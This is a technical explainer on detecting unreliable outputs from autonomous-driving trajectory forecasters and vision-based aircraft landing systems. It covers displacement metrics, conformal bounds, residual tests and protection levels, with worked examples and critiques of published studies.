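A planner needs a vehicle's position a few seconds from now as well as its current position. A trajectory forecaster takes the recent positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, usually with a map, and predicts their positions at regular future steps. It has no access to a driver's intentions, so a typical model outputs several possible paths with a probability for each.

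For a path with predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and true positions $p_t$ over $T$ steps, the standard measures are the average and final displacement errors,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T \rVert.$$

When a model predicts several paths, the measured error depends on which ones it includes. *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark built from recordings of Yandex's self-driving cars, defines separate error measures for the most probable path, the path closest to the truth (best-of-k), and the probability-weighted average over all paths.

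### A car at a junction

Suppose a car moving at 5 m/s will reach a junction in 3 s. The model predicts its position every 0.5 s for the next 6 s, or twelve steps. It gives a probability of 0.6 to going straight and 0.4 to a sharp right turn at the same speed. The two predicted paths are identical up to the junction and 21 m apart at the end. The car then turns right, following the second path exactly.

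| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable path | 6.2 m | 21.2 m |
| Best of two | 0 m | 0 m |
| Probability-weighted | 3.7 m | 12.7 m |

Whether this forecast failed depends on the planner. If the planner uses only the most probable path, it may steer into the space the car is turning into, so the 21 m error matters. If it keeps clear of both paths, the forecast was adequate. Testing whether the 40% probability was calibrated requires data from many similar junctions.

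A model can easily lower its best-of-k error by predicting many different paths. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) argues that this metric overstates performance because nobody can identify the closest path while driving, and reports the average error of 20 sampled paths instead.

But averages penalise a correct forecast of two outcomes. If the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are right, the expected weighted ADE at the junction is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 6.2 = 3.0 m. A model that put all its probability on going straight would have an expected error of only 0.4 × 6.2 = 2.5 m.

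*Shifts* describes a worse case, a T-junction where a car must turn left or right but the weighted error favours a path straight ahead. In its numerical example, outcomes near −10 and 10 are equally likely, and the weighted error is 201.5 for predicting both and 101.5 for predicting 0 twice. These figures match squared distances. With ordinary distances, as in the ADE, the errors would be about 10.4 and 10.0, so the weighted error would hardly distinguish a good forecast from an impossible one. A likelihood-based measure gives the correct pair a clearly better score.

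For a planner that can handle several paths, a forecast can reasonably be counted as a failure if no path given at least a 5% probability stays within the tolerance. The junction forecast passes, but would fail if it had given the turn only 2%. At most 20 paths can reach 5%, which limits the benefit of guessing widely.

### Spread, disagreement and predicted error

At the junction, the predicted final position has a standard deviation of 10.4 m. An error score based on this spread would reject the forecast, even though both paths are plausible and the probabilities may be correct. A large spread is a reason to reject a forecast only if the planner can use just one path.

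Two sets of models can have the same average prediction but differ in how much the models disagree. Three models might all give going straight a probability of 0.6, while three others give it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which also averages 0.6. The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty about the manoeuvre. Subtracting the average of the models' individual entropies leaves the disagreement, known as mutual information.

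| Probabilities of going straight | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.673 | 0.536 | 0.137 |

The second group's probabilities are less trustworthy, perhaps because the junction is unlike those in the training data.

A third option is to predict the displacement error itself. The expected ADE of the most probable path is 2.5 m for both groups if the average probabilities are right, while the expected best-of-two error is close to zero. An error predictor therefore has to be trained on whichever of these errors matters for planning.

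In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) use a single network to estimate uncertainty about positions and about path probabilities. For the probabilities, the network outputs values that act like counts. Counts of 6 and 4 give the same probabilities as counts of 60 and 40, 0.6 and 0.4, but with less evidence. They use evidential regression for the positions, so the earlier objection about separating noise from model error applies. They also cite evidence that estimates of noise and model error tend to be strongly correlated.

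### Does disagreement find the failures?

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared scores of these kinds in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*. Their main model, GRIP+++, first classifies a road user's manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping, then predicts a 3-second path for each manoeuvre. They trained a deep ensemble of five models on SinD, a set of 13,248 trajectories from an intersection with traffic lights.

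The table shows how well each score detected misclassified manoeuvres, and how much of the oracle's reduction in ADE it achieved when the highest-scoring paths were rejected.

| Score | AUROC, wrong manoeuvre | Share of oracle's gain, ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.918 | 47% |
| Total entropy | 0.911 | 46% |
| Average entropy | 0.903 | 46% |
| Disagreement on probabilities | 0.864 | 47% |
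| Spread between manoeuvres' paths | – | 68% |
| Spread between models' paths | – | 79% |

Shao and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that model uncertainty detects failures better than motion uncertainty, their term for uncertainty about what the road user will do. However, they measured the error of the path predicted for the manoeuvre that the road user actually made. If a car turned right, they compared its movement with the models' right-turn paths, even if the models had predicted that it would go straight. This removes the errors caused by predicting the wrong manoeuvre, which motion uncertainty should be best at detecting.

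The winning score also uses the models' paths for the true manoeuvre, which is unknown while the car is driving. The result therefore shows that disagreement can predict how accurate a path is once the manoeuvre is known. Disagreement was the weakest score for finding wrong manoeuvres.

Average disagreement was higher in new places, rising from 0.068 on SinD to 0.100 at an intersection in Bulgaria and 0.148 at one in the United States. The AUROC of total entropy for detecting wrong manoeuvres was 0.914 in Bulgaria but only 0.792 in the United States.

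Results also varied between forecasters, so a developer cannot assume that a score chosen for one will work for another. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, spread achieved 78% of the oracle's gain in best-of-k ADE with an ensemble of Trajectron++ models but only 27% with an ensemble of PGP models. Shao and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from PGP's random sampling and clustering, which affect how far apart its output paths are.

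### Predicting the displacement error

*Shifts* introduced a common benchmark for this research. Its standard training set contains 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather, and its test set adds other cities, rain and snow. Each forecast consists of up to five paths and one overall uncertainty score. The benchmark evaluates that score with a retention curve. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) explains that this curve is computed by replacing the most uncertain predictions with the truth and averaging the error over all cases. Rejected cases therefore count as zero error, as if a perfect fallback handled them without penalty. If the system accepts 80% of forecasts with a mean error of 1 m, the retention curve is at 0.8 m, while the selective risk is 1 m.

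*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) adds a small error predictor to an already trained forecaster. The predictor estimates the logarithm of the weighted ADE from the forecaster's internal features and takes 0.09 ms to run. It gave an area under the retention curve of 0.232 m, compared with 0.536 m for random rejection and 0.190 m for the oracle, so it achieved 88% of the possible improvement over random rejection. A likelihood-based score achieved 84%, and the confidence score from *Shifts* achieved 28%.

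Using weighted ADE as the target makes the 88% harder to interpret. At the junction, this error is 3.7 m if the car turns and 2.5 m if it goes straight, so an error predictor trained on it learns to flag the junction even when the forecast includes both outcomes. A planner that can handle both outcomes would gain little from rejecting the forecast.

The error predictor also distinguished the new conditions from the familiar ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.52. A separate model, which estimated how common the internal features were in training, reached only 0.57. Wiederer and colleagues left open how a planner should use either score.

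### Errors that change the plan

Displacement error ignores whether a mistake affects the car. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), simple error measures are often sufficient where road users interact little, as on highways. Elsewhere, a 3 m error towards the car's lane is much more serious than an equal error away from it.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore measure errors through the planner's cost, which rises with, for example, the risk of collision. Their detector works as follows:

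1. Sample $M$ possible futures from the forecast and calculate the planner's cost in each.
2. When that moment arrives, calculate the cost from the observed positions.
3. Raise an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as $M - n$ of the predicted costs.

They call it an anomaly if the observed cost lies in the top fraction $p$ of the forecast's cost distribution. The bound on the false-alarm rate is

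$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i},$$

and the bound on the miss rate is one minus this sum. With 100 samples, $p = 5\%$ and $n = 9$, the miss rate is at most 2.8%, but the bound on false alarms is 97.2%. The two bounds always add up to 100%, so only one can be useful at a time. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis, since the detector can achieve low rates of both.

The guarantee accounts only for random error in sampling the predicted costs. It needs no calibration data, but it does not establish that a top-5% cost is what a person would call a dangerous failure. Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 forecasts from the nuPlan dataset by eye and found such failures in 3.5% of them. Their detector, set for a miss rate below 5%, missed 13.9% of these failures.

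The detector ranked forecasts much better than a score based on how improbable the observed movement was, with an AUROC of 0.946 compared with 0.693. At its best threshold, it had a false-alarm rate of 8.4% and a miss rate of 7.9%. In 1,000 forecasts, it would raise about 32 correct alarms and 81 false ones.

This detector needs observed positions, so it responds as the failure happens. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021) tested a similar check, which flags a forecaster as unreliable when a person's latest movements were too improbable under its earlier forecast. A score available at the time of the forecast gives the planner more time to react, but a late alarm can still stop the planner from relying on a forecast that has already gone wrong.

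Newer monitors try to detect lasting changes in the errors. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes low-error from high-error periods and accumulates evidence of a shift. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also monitors displacement errors. A car can collect these errors without anyone labelling them, because it observes the true path within seconds. But it can calculate the ADE of a 5 s forecast only after 5 s, when a car travelling at 10 m/s has covered 50 m.

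### Errors that grow with time

A common failure criterion, given as an example in the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is a final error above 2 m. Forecasts can exceed this limit much more easily at longer horizons. An error of 2 m after 0.5 s would require an unexpected acceleration of 16 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage. After 6 s, a speed error of 0.33 m/s is enough.

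Thresholds therefore have to grow with the horizon. This is usually safe enough, because the planner gets new forecasts before the vehicle reaches the distant part of its path. The direction of the error matters too, since a sideways error of 2 m can place a car in the next lane in the forecast.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 puts conformal bounds around forecasts instead of only ranking them. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies split conformal prediction separately at each time step to a forecaster that assumes constant speed and direction. In an example from nuScenes, the 90% radius grows from about 1 m at 0.5 s to about 27 m at 6 s. The paper states that these radii do not guarantee coverage over the whole horizon.

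The difference is large. With twelve steps, each bound can fail on 10% of paths, and the chance that all twelve hold depends on whether the failures coincide:

| Failures at different steps | Chance that all twelve bounds hold |
|---|---|
| Always on the same paths | 90% |
| Independent | 28% |
| On different paths as far as possible | 0% |

Real errors are correlated because a car that makes an unexpected turn stays off the predicted path. The chance is therefore probably well above 28%, but the separate guarantees do not set a minimum.

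The simplest solution is to divide the allowed failure rate by the number of steps, as *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) does. For a 90% guarantee over twelve steps, each step needs a 99.2% bound and at least 119 calibration paths. If the errors were Gaussian with equal spread in both directions, every radius would grow by 44%, so a radius of 27 m would become 39 m.

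### One bound for the whole path

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes dividing the failure rate as naive and instead uses a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that gives each path a single score. One such score is

$$s = \max_t \frac{\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert}{w_t},$$

where $w_t$ is a typical error at step $t$. Suppose $w_t$ grows evenly from 0.5 m at the first step to 6 m at the twelfth. With 99 calibration paths, a 90% guarantee uses the 90th smallest score. If that is 2, the radius is 1 m at the first step and 12 m at the last, and all twelve bounds hold together with a probability of at least 90%. Without the weights, the large errors at the end would set one radius for every step, and the region half a second ahead could block the whole road.

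The weights should come from separate data, which leaves fewer trajectories for calibration. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured the effect of this split on vehicle forecasts. Prediction regions from standard conformal methods contained 95.0% of trajectories on average over 500 calibration runs, as intended. But for the longest horizon described in the paper, the standard deviation of this coverage between runs was 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for methods that split the data, compared with 0.5 for one that did not.

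A bound around one path still works badly at a junction. To include the turn, a circle centred on the straight path must have a radius of at least 21 m at the last step, and so an area of about 1,400 m². Two circles of radius 3 m, one around each path, cover 57 m² in total. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) builds sets from several such regions. At about the same 90% coverage, these sets were far smaller than a single box on most pedestrian and driving datasets, with sides typically two to three times shorter. On one pedestrian scene, HOTEL, a competing method that also combines several regions, had smaller sets.

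Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrate separate error bounds for situations such as intersections and roundabouts. They measure errors along and across the lane, and get bounds for the whole path using a copula, which models how errors at different time steps depend on each other. They also try to find the step after which the forecast is no longer reliable, so a planner could, for example, keep the first 2 s of a path and reject the rest.

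However, their error score uses the closest path at each step, chosen separately for each direction. At the junction, this score is zero whichever way the car goes. The bounds may be narrow, but they do not apply to the most probable path alone. They may not even apply to the paths taken together, because the path closest along the lane can differ from the path closest across it, so the true position could lie outside the boxes around all the paths.

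Another family of methods, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts its bounds as new errors arrive. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) notes that this gives the right coverage in the long run but does not guarantee coverage at all steps of a trajectory at once.

### When the planner needs a forecast anyway

A planner still has to account for a pedestrian whose forecast it rejects, so it must replace the forecast with something more cautious, such as a region that covers more of the pedestrian's possible movements. The fallback could also be another forecaster, since the planner in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* can assign different forecasters, each with its own radii, to different obstacles. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and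 trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses the total variance of an ensemble's pedestrian forecasts in planning instead of rejecting forecasts outright.

Wider bounds help only while the car can still act on them. If every vehicle had a 27 m circle around its predicted position 6 s ahead, the planner would rarely find a free path in town. It may have to plan mainly with the first few seconds of the forecast and keep enough room to stop.

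A cautious default often amounts to a speed limit. Suppose the system rejects the forecast for a pedestrian at the kerb, and the planner assumes that the pedestrian may step out 8 m ahead. With the 0.5 s reaction time and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier example, the car can stop in time only at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) or slower. If it is already going faster, the rejection came too late to guarantee a stop.

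Always assuming the worst of everyone on the road leads to needless caution. In Farid and colleagues' test, a detector that assumed other road users might actively try to cause a collision raised false alarms in 23.7% of cases at its best threshold. *Shifts* suggests extra caution or help from a remote operator when uncertainty is high. A test of a reject option for forecasts should therefore run the planner with its fallback and count both the collisions the fallback avoids and the needless braking it causes.

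## Aircraft position from runway images

The braking example needed its own calculation to decide which errors were failures. Aviation already has standard terms for this, which engineers developed for satellite navigation. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes accuracy as a property of a navigation system as a whole, and integrity as a criterion for deciding in real time whether to use the system.

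### Alert limits and protection levels

The alert limit is the largest error that is safe for the operation, which makes it a tolerance. An aircraft cannot observe its true error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the system is available and the crew can use its output. Otherwise they rely on other instruments. With an alert limit of 10 m, there are four combinations:

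| | True error 4 m | True error 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Protection level 8 m | Available and safe | Hazardous misleading information |
| Protection level 12 m | Needless rejection | Correct rejection |

Hazardous misleading information is a silent failure, an error above the alert limit with no alarm. The integrity risk is the probability of such a failure over all outputs, not just the accepted ones. Availability is the fraction of time the crew can use the system, so it corresponds to the acceptance rate.

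A US National Academies text on WAAS, a system that corrects GPS signals, uses a slightly stricter definition and counts any error above the protection level as hazardously misleading. A 9 m error with a protection level of 8 m would count under that definition, even though the error is within the 10 m alert limit.

### From runway corners to a pose

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate an aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from a single image of the runway. Their system has three stages:

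1. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and predicts a variance for each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the pose from which the real corners, whose positions are known from surveys, would appear closest to the predicted locations. Corners with a high variance have less weight.
3. A test rejects the image if the four locations do not fit together.

For each corner, the network scores the cells of a coarse grid, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the cell positions. If two neighbouring cells centred at 96 and 128 pixels have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate is 104 pixels. Averaging lets the network locate a corner to within much less than the grid spacing.

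Valentin and colleagues trained the network with the Gaussian loss on images from LARD, a public runway dataset. On 1,261 validation images, the mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on network size. Versions with a conventional output layer had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. They cropped every image around the runway beforehand, so the results exclude cases where a real system would fail to find the runway.

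### Testing whether the corners fit together

The third stage adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite receivers use to detect faulty signals. After the solver has found a pose, the system projects the real corners back into the image. The residual here is the gap between a corner's predicted location $(u_k, v_k)$ and its reprojected location $(\hat u_k, \hat v_k)$. The test statistic for $n$ keypoints is

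$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[\frac{(u_k - \hat u_k)^2}{\sigma_{u,k}^2} + \frac{(v_k - \hat v_k)^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2}\right].$$

If the errors are Gaussian with the predicted variances, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n - 6$ degrees of freedom, because the solver adjusts six numbers to fit $2n$ coordinates. With four corners, there are two degrees of freedom, and the chance that $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for a fault-free image is $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 23 gives about one false alarm per 100,000 fault-free images.

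This rate depends strongly on calibration. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than the predicted ones, the same threshold gives about 34 times as many false alarms.

Valentin and colleagues tested detection by simulating a mistake the network sometimes makes, in which it places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The statistics for these cases were clearly separated from those for normal predictions. However, they tested only this type of fault and did not report the size of the resulting pose errors.

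The paper appears to contain two misprints that would affect an implementation. The printed algorithm rejects an image when the probability density of $s$ is high, which is when the corners fit well, but the text describes the opposite rule. The printed training loss gives the logarithm of the variance twice its proper weight, which would make the predicted standard deviations about 29% too small.

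### Calculating a protection level

A fault can pass the residual test and still shift the pose. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large the resulting error could be. Their case study allows an integrity risk of $10^{-5}$ and a false-alarm rate of $10^{-5}$, and assumes that each corner has a fault with probability $10^{-4}$. A fault is any error outside the Gaussian noise model, such as a misidentified corner. With these values, the algorithm works as follows:

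1. **Divide the risk.** The probability of two or more faulty corners is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The system cannot monitor these cases, so the algorithm subtracts them from the budget. It assigns half of the remainder, about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, to ordinary noise and half to single faults.
2. **Set the detection threshold.** The false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 23 for $s$, or 4.8 for its square root.
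3. **Find the worst undetected fault.** One corner is faulty in about 4 of every 10,000 images, so the system can afford to miss $5 \times 10^{-6} / (4 \times 10^{-4})$, or about 1.2%, of these faults. It misses that share when the fault adds about 7.0 to the residual, measured in standard deviations. For each corner, the algorithm then finds the direction of fault that causes the largest pose error per unit of residual. This ratio is called the slope.
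4. **Allow for ordinary noise.** The algorithm multiplies the standard deviation of the pose estimate by a factor that depends on the risk assigned to noise.
5. **Add the two terms.**

For each of the six pose values $j$, the protection level is

$$\text{PL}_j = g_j \bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the largest slope over the four corners, $\bar\lambda$ is the 7.0 from step 3, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation from ordinary noise, and $k$ is the factor from step 4.

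Suppose an application allows a total risk of $10^{-7}$, of which noise gets $5 \times 10^{-8}$. A Gaussian error has that probability of exceeding $k$ standard deviations in either direction when $k$ is about 5.45. If the standard deviation of the height estimate is 0.5 m, noise contributes about 2.7 m to the protection level. With the case study's budget, which is 100 times larger, $k$ is 4.57 and the contribution is 2.3 m. Under the Gaussian assumption, reducing the risk a hundredfold raises the noise contribution by only about a fifth.

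For an image that passes the residual test, the protection level depends on the viewing geometry and the predicted variances, not on the size of the residual. Two such images with the same geometry and variances have the same protection level even if one contains a fault, so the system needs both checks.

### The runway case study

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with 1 pixel of noise on each coordinate. The table shows the protection levels.

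| Setup | Along the track | Across the track and in height |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners, 2 km away | over 700 m | 24–52 m |
| Four corners, 2 km away, orientation known | below 140 m | about 2.5 m and 6 m |
| Four corners, 1 km away | over 400 m | – |
| 20 keypoints, 1 km away | about 32 m | – |
| 30 keypoints, 1 km away | below 26 m | – |

The aircraft's position along the track matters less than its height, because on a 3° glide path a 100 m error along the track changes the intended height by only about 5 m. But a 400 m error changes it by 21 m.

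These results come from a simulation with no real images. The researchers report the size of the protection levels but not how often simulated errors exceeded them, so the case study shows how tight the bounds are but does not test whether they hold.

### Why four corners are not enough

Four corners provide eight measurements for six unknowns. If one corner is faulty, the other three provide six measurements, just enough to determine the pose. If two are faulty, only four reliable measurements remain, which is too few. In general, a system can monitor faults in at most $n - m/2$ keypoints at once, where $n$ is the number of keypoints and $m$ is the number of unknowns. Monitoring two faults therefore takes at least five keypoints.

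Even a single fault can be very hard to detect. In the case study, the 50 m wide runway appears about 368 pixels wide at its near end, 1 km away, and 92 pixels wide at its far end. The solver estimates the distance mainly from the near width, because it can fit the vertical positions of the corners by adjusting the height and pitch. If the network places one near corner 10 pixels too far inwards, the near end looks 358 pixels wide, and the estimated distance increases by about 28 m. At that distance, the far end should look only 0.6 pixels narrower than it does in the image. This mismatch is smaller than the noise, so the image passes the test.

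A rough calculation with this geometry gives a fault term of about 430 m and a noise term of about 18 m, which agrees with the reported total of over 400 m. Almost all of the protection level therefore comes from faults that the residual test could miss. Extra keypoints along the runway edges help mainly because each corner can be compared with them. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues show that the fault term shrinks roughly as $n^{-3/4}$ and the noise term as $n^{-1/2}$, so the noise term eventually becomes the larger one.

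The algorithm treats the relation between pixels and pose as linear, which is accurate only for small errors. Without this approximation, a fault that adds 7.0 to the residual can shift the estimated distance by about 480 m, more than the calculated protection level of about 450 m. Both values exceed any reasonable alert limit, but developers should check the approximation wherever the protection level is a large fraction of the distance.

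Some faults leave little or no residual. If every predicted corner is 10 pixels too low, the solver can fit the corners almost perfectly by changing the pitch by about 0.08°. If the network finds the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the solver can fit them perfectly, but the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

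If a separate source, such as the aircraft's inertial system, supplies the orientation, the number of unknowns falls from six to three. Four corners are then enough to monitor two faults, and a shift of all the corners is no longer easily mistaken for a change in pitch. But the case study treats the supplied orientation as exact. With its camera, a pitch error of 0.1° shifts the whole runway by about 13 pixels in the image, while the assumed noise is 1 pixel.

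### How well the assumptions hold

The noise term assumes that errors remain Gaussian more than five standard deviations from the mean. If they instead followed a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the probability of an error beyond 5.45 standard deviations would rise from 5 in 100 million to about 12 in 100,000, more than 2,000 times as high. An ordinary calibration plot would not reveal the difference, because the two distributions look similar near the centre. Confirming the lower probability by counting would take about 60 million independent images with no such error.

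If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than predicted, an error beyond the noise term is more than 100 times as likely as intended.

The algorithm also assumes that corners fail independently. Glare, haze or a misidentified runway edge could easily affect two corners at once, and the 184 m mistake in Valentin and colleagues' test moves both far corners. With the case study's values, if more than about one in 40 faults involved two or more corners, these unmonitored cases would use up the entire risk budget, and the system could not provide a valid protection level.

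In the case study's geometry, the 184 m mistake would add about 3.1 to the residual, below the threshold of 4.8, so the test would usually miss it. The resulting height error would be only about 2.4 m. A fault's effect on the pose therefore can't be judged from its size on the runway, and a useful evaluation would measure both the detection rate and the pose errors caused by missed faults.

The probability of $10^{-4}$ for a fault in each corner is also an assumption. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that no calibrated fault model exists for neural-network keypoints and leave developing one to future work. If the true probability were above about 0.13%, double faults alone would exceed the budget, even if corners failed independently. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than $10^{-4}$ would take about 30,000 independent corners without a fault. The validation set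 in the 2025 study had only 5,044 corners, four from each image.

Satellite navigation has a stronger basis for its fault rates, including historical monitoring data. The aviation rule *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6 ICAO Annex 10* (2019) limits the probability of a large GPS range error without an alert within 10 seconds to $10^{-5}$ per hour for any satellite. Even so, according to the National Academies text, the threat model (the description of what can go wrong) was the most important lesson from WAAS and the part that was originally most lacking.

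The rule for GPS is also a rate per hour, and so is the International Civil Aviation Organization's integrity requirement for en-route flight, which allows a risk of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The case study does not give a time unit for its budget. If $10^{-5}$ applies to each image, a camera taking 30 images a second would produce about one case of hazardous misleading information per hour of use. If errors lasted for many images, there would be fewer separate incidents, but each would last longer. A developer therefore has to convert the requirement for the whole approach into a budget for each image.

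### Adding uncertainty to an existing detector

An error predictor can also supply the variances for a keypoint detector that is already trained. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates to YOLO-Pose, a family of fast networks that detect objects and their keypoints in one step. The researchers freeze the original network and train extra outputs on its errors. For each keypoint, these outputs give the variance in both directions and the correlation between them. The researchers then rescale these estimates using held-out data.

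The first test of the method used COCO, with keypoints such as knees and shoulders in photographs of people. The observed coverage of the predicted regions differed from the stated coverage by an average of about 6 percentage points with a Gaussian distribution and about 0.2 points with a Student's t-distribution.

The original detector's training loss could explain the heavy tails. Its gradient for an error of $r$, in units that allow for the size of the object, is proportional to

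$$r\,e^{-r^2/2}.$$

An error of 4 units therefore has about 1/450 as much influence on training as an error of 1 unit, so training does little to correct the network's largest errors. A protection level based on Gaussian noise would be particularly risky for such a detector unless the fault model covered those errors.

The predicted variances helped to find unreliable keypoints. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, ranking keypoints by predicted variance scored 0.935 with the smaller of two networks, compared with 0.913 for the detector's own visibility score and 0.791 for a random order. The researchers chose a threshold that rejected about 17% of keypoints.

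Klushyn and colleagues used more than a million real images from landing approaches to several airports, taken by day and night from about 6 km before the runway until touchdown. The Gaussian distribution fitted the corner errors much better than it fitted the errors on COCO, probably because runways vary less in shape and visibility than people do. This supports the Gaussian model for ordinary errors, but the calibration plots do not cover the extreme tails that a protection level depends on.

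The uncertainty was less well calibrated for the aircraft's position than for the runway corners. The researchers say this is because the linear approximation is poor at long range, where the runway covers few pixels, and because the calculation treats the camera's properties and mounting as exact. Improving the corner variances would not fix either problem, so a team should also compare predicted and observed errors in the final position.

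The fog at Charlotte Douglas airport was unlike the training data. The detector failed in several frames, and the predicted variances did not consistently increase. This is especially dangerous for a protection level because both of its terms are proportional to the predicted standard deviation. If the true errors are three times as large as predicted, the protection level is a third of what it should be. The residual test may detect the mismatch if the predicted corner positions are inconsistent with each other, but not if the fog shifts them together.

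Rejecting individual keypoints can also weaken fault detection. If the system discards one of four corners because of its high variance, the other three provide exactly six measurements for six unknowns. The solver can then fit them perfectly, whatever their errors, so the residual is always zero. A system that estimates the full pose from four corners should either keep the uncertain corner with a low weight or reject the whole image. A system with more keypoints or a reliable external orientation can discard a corner and still check the rest.
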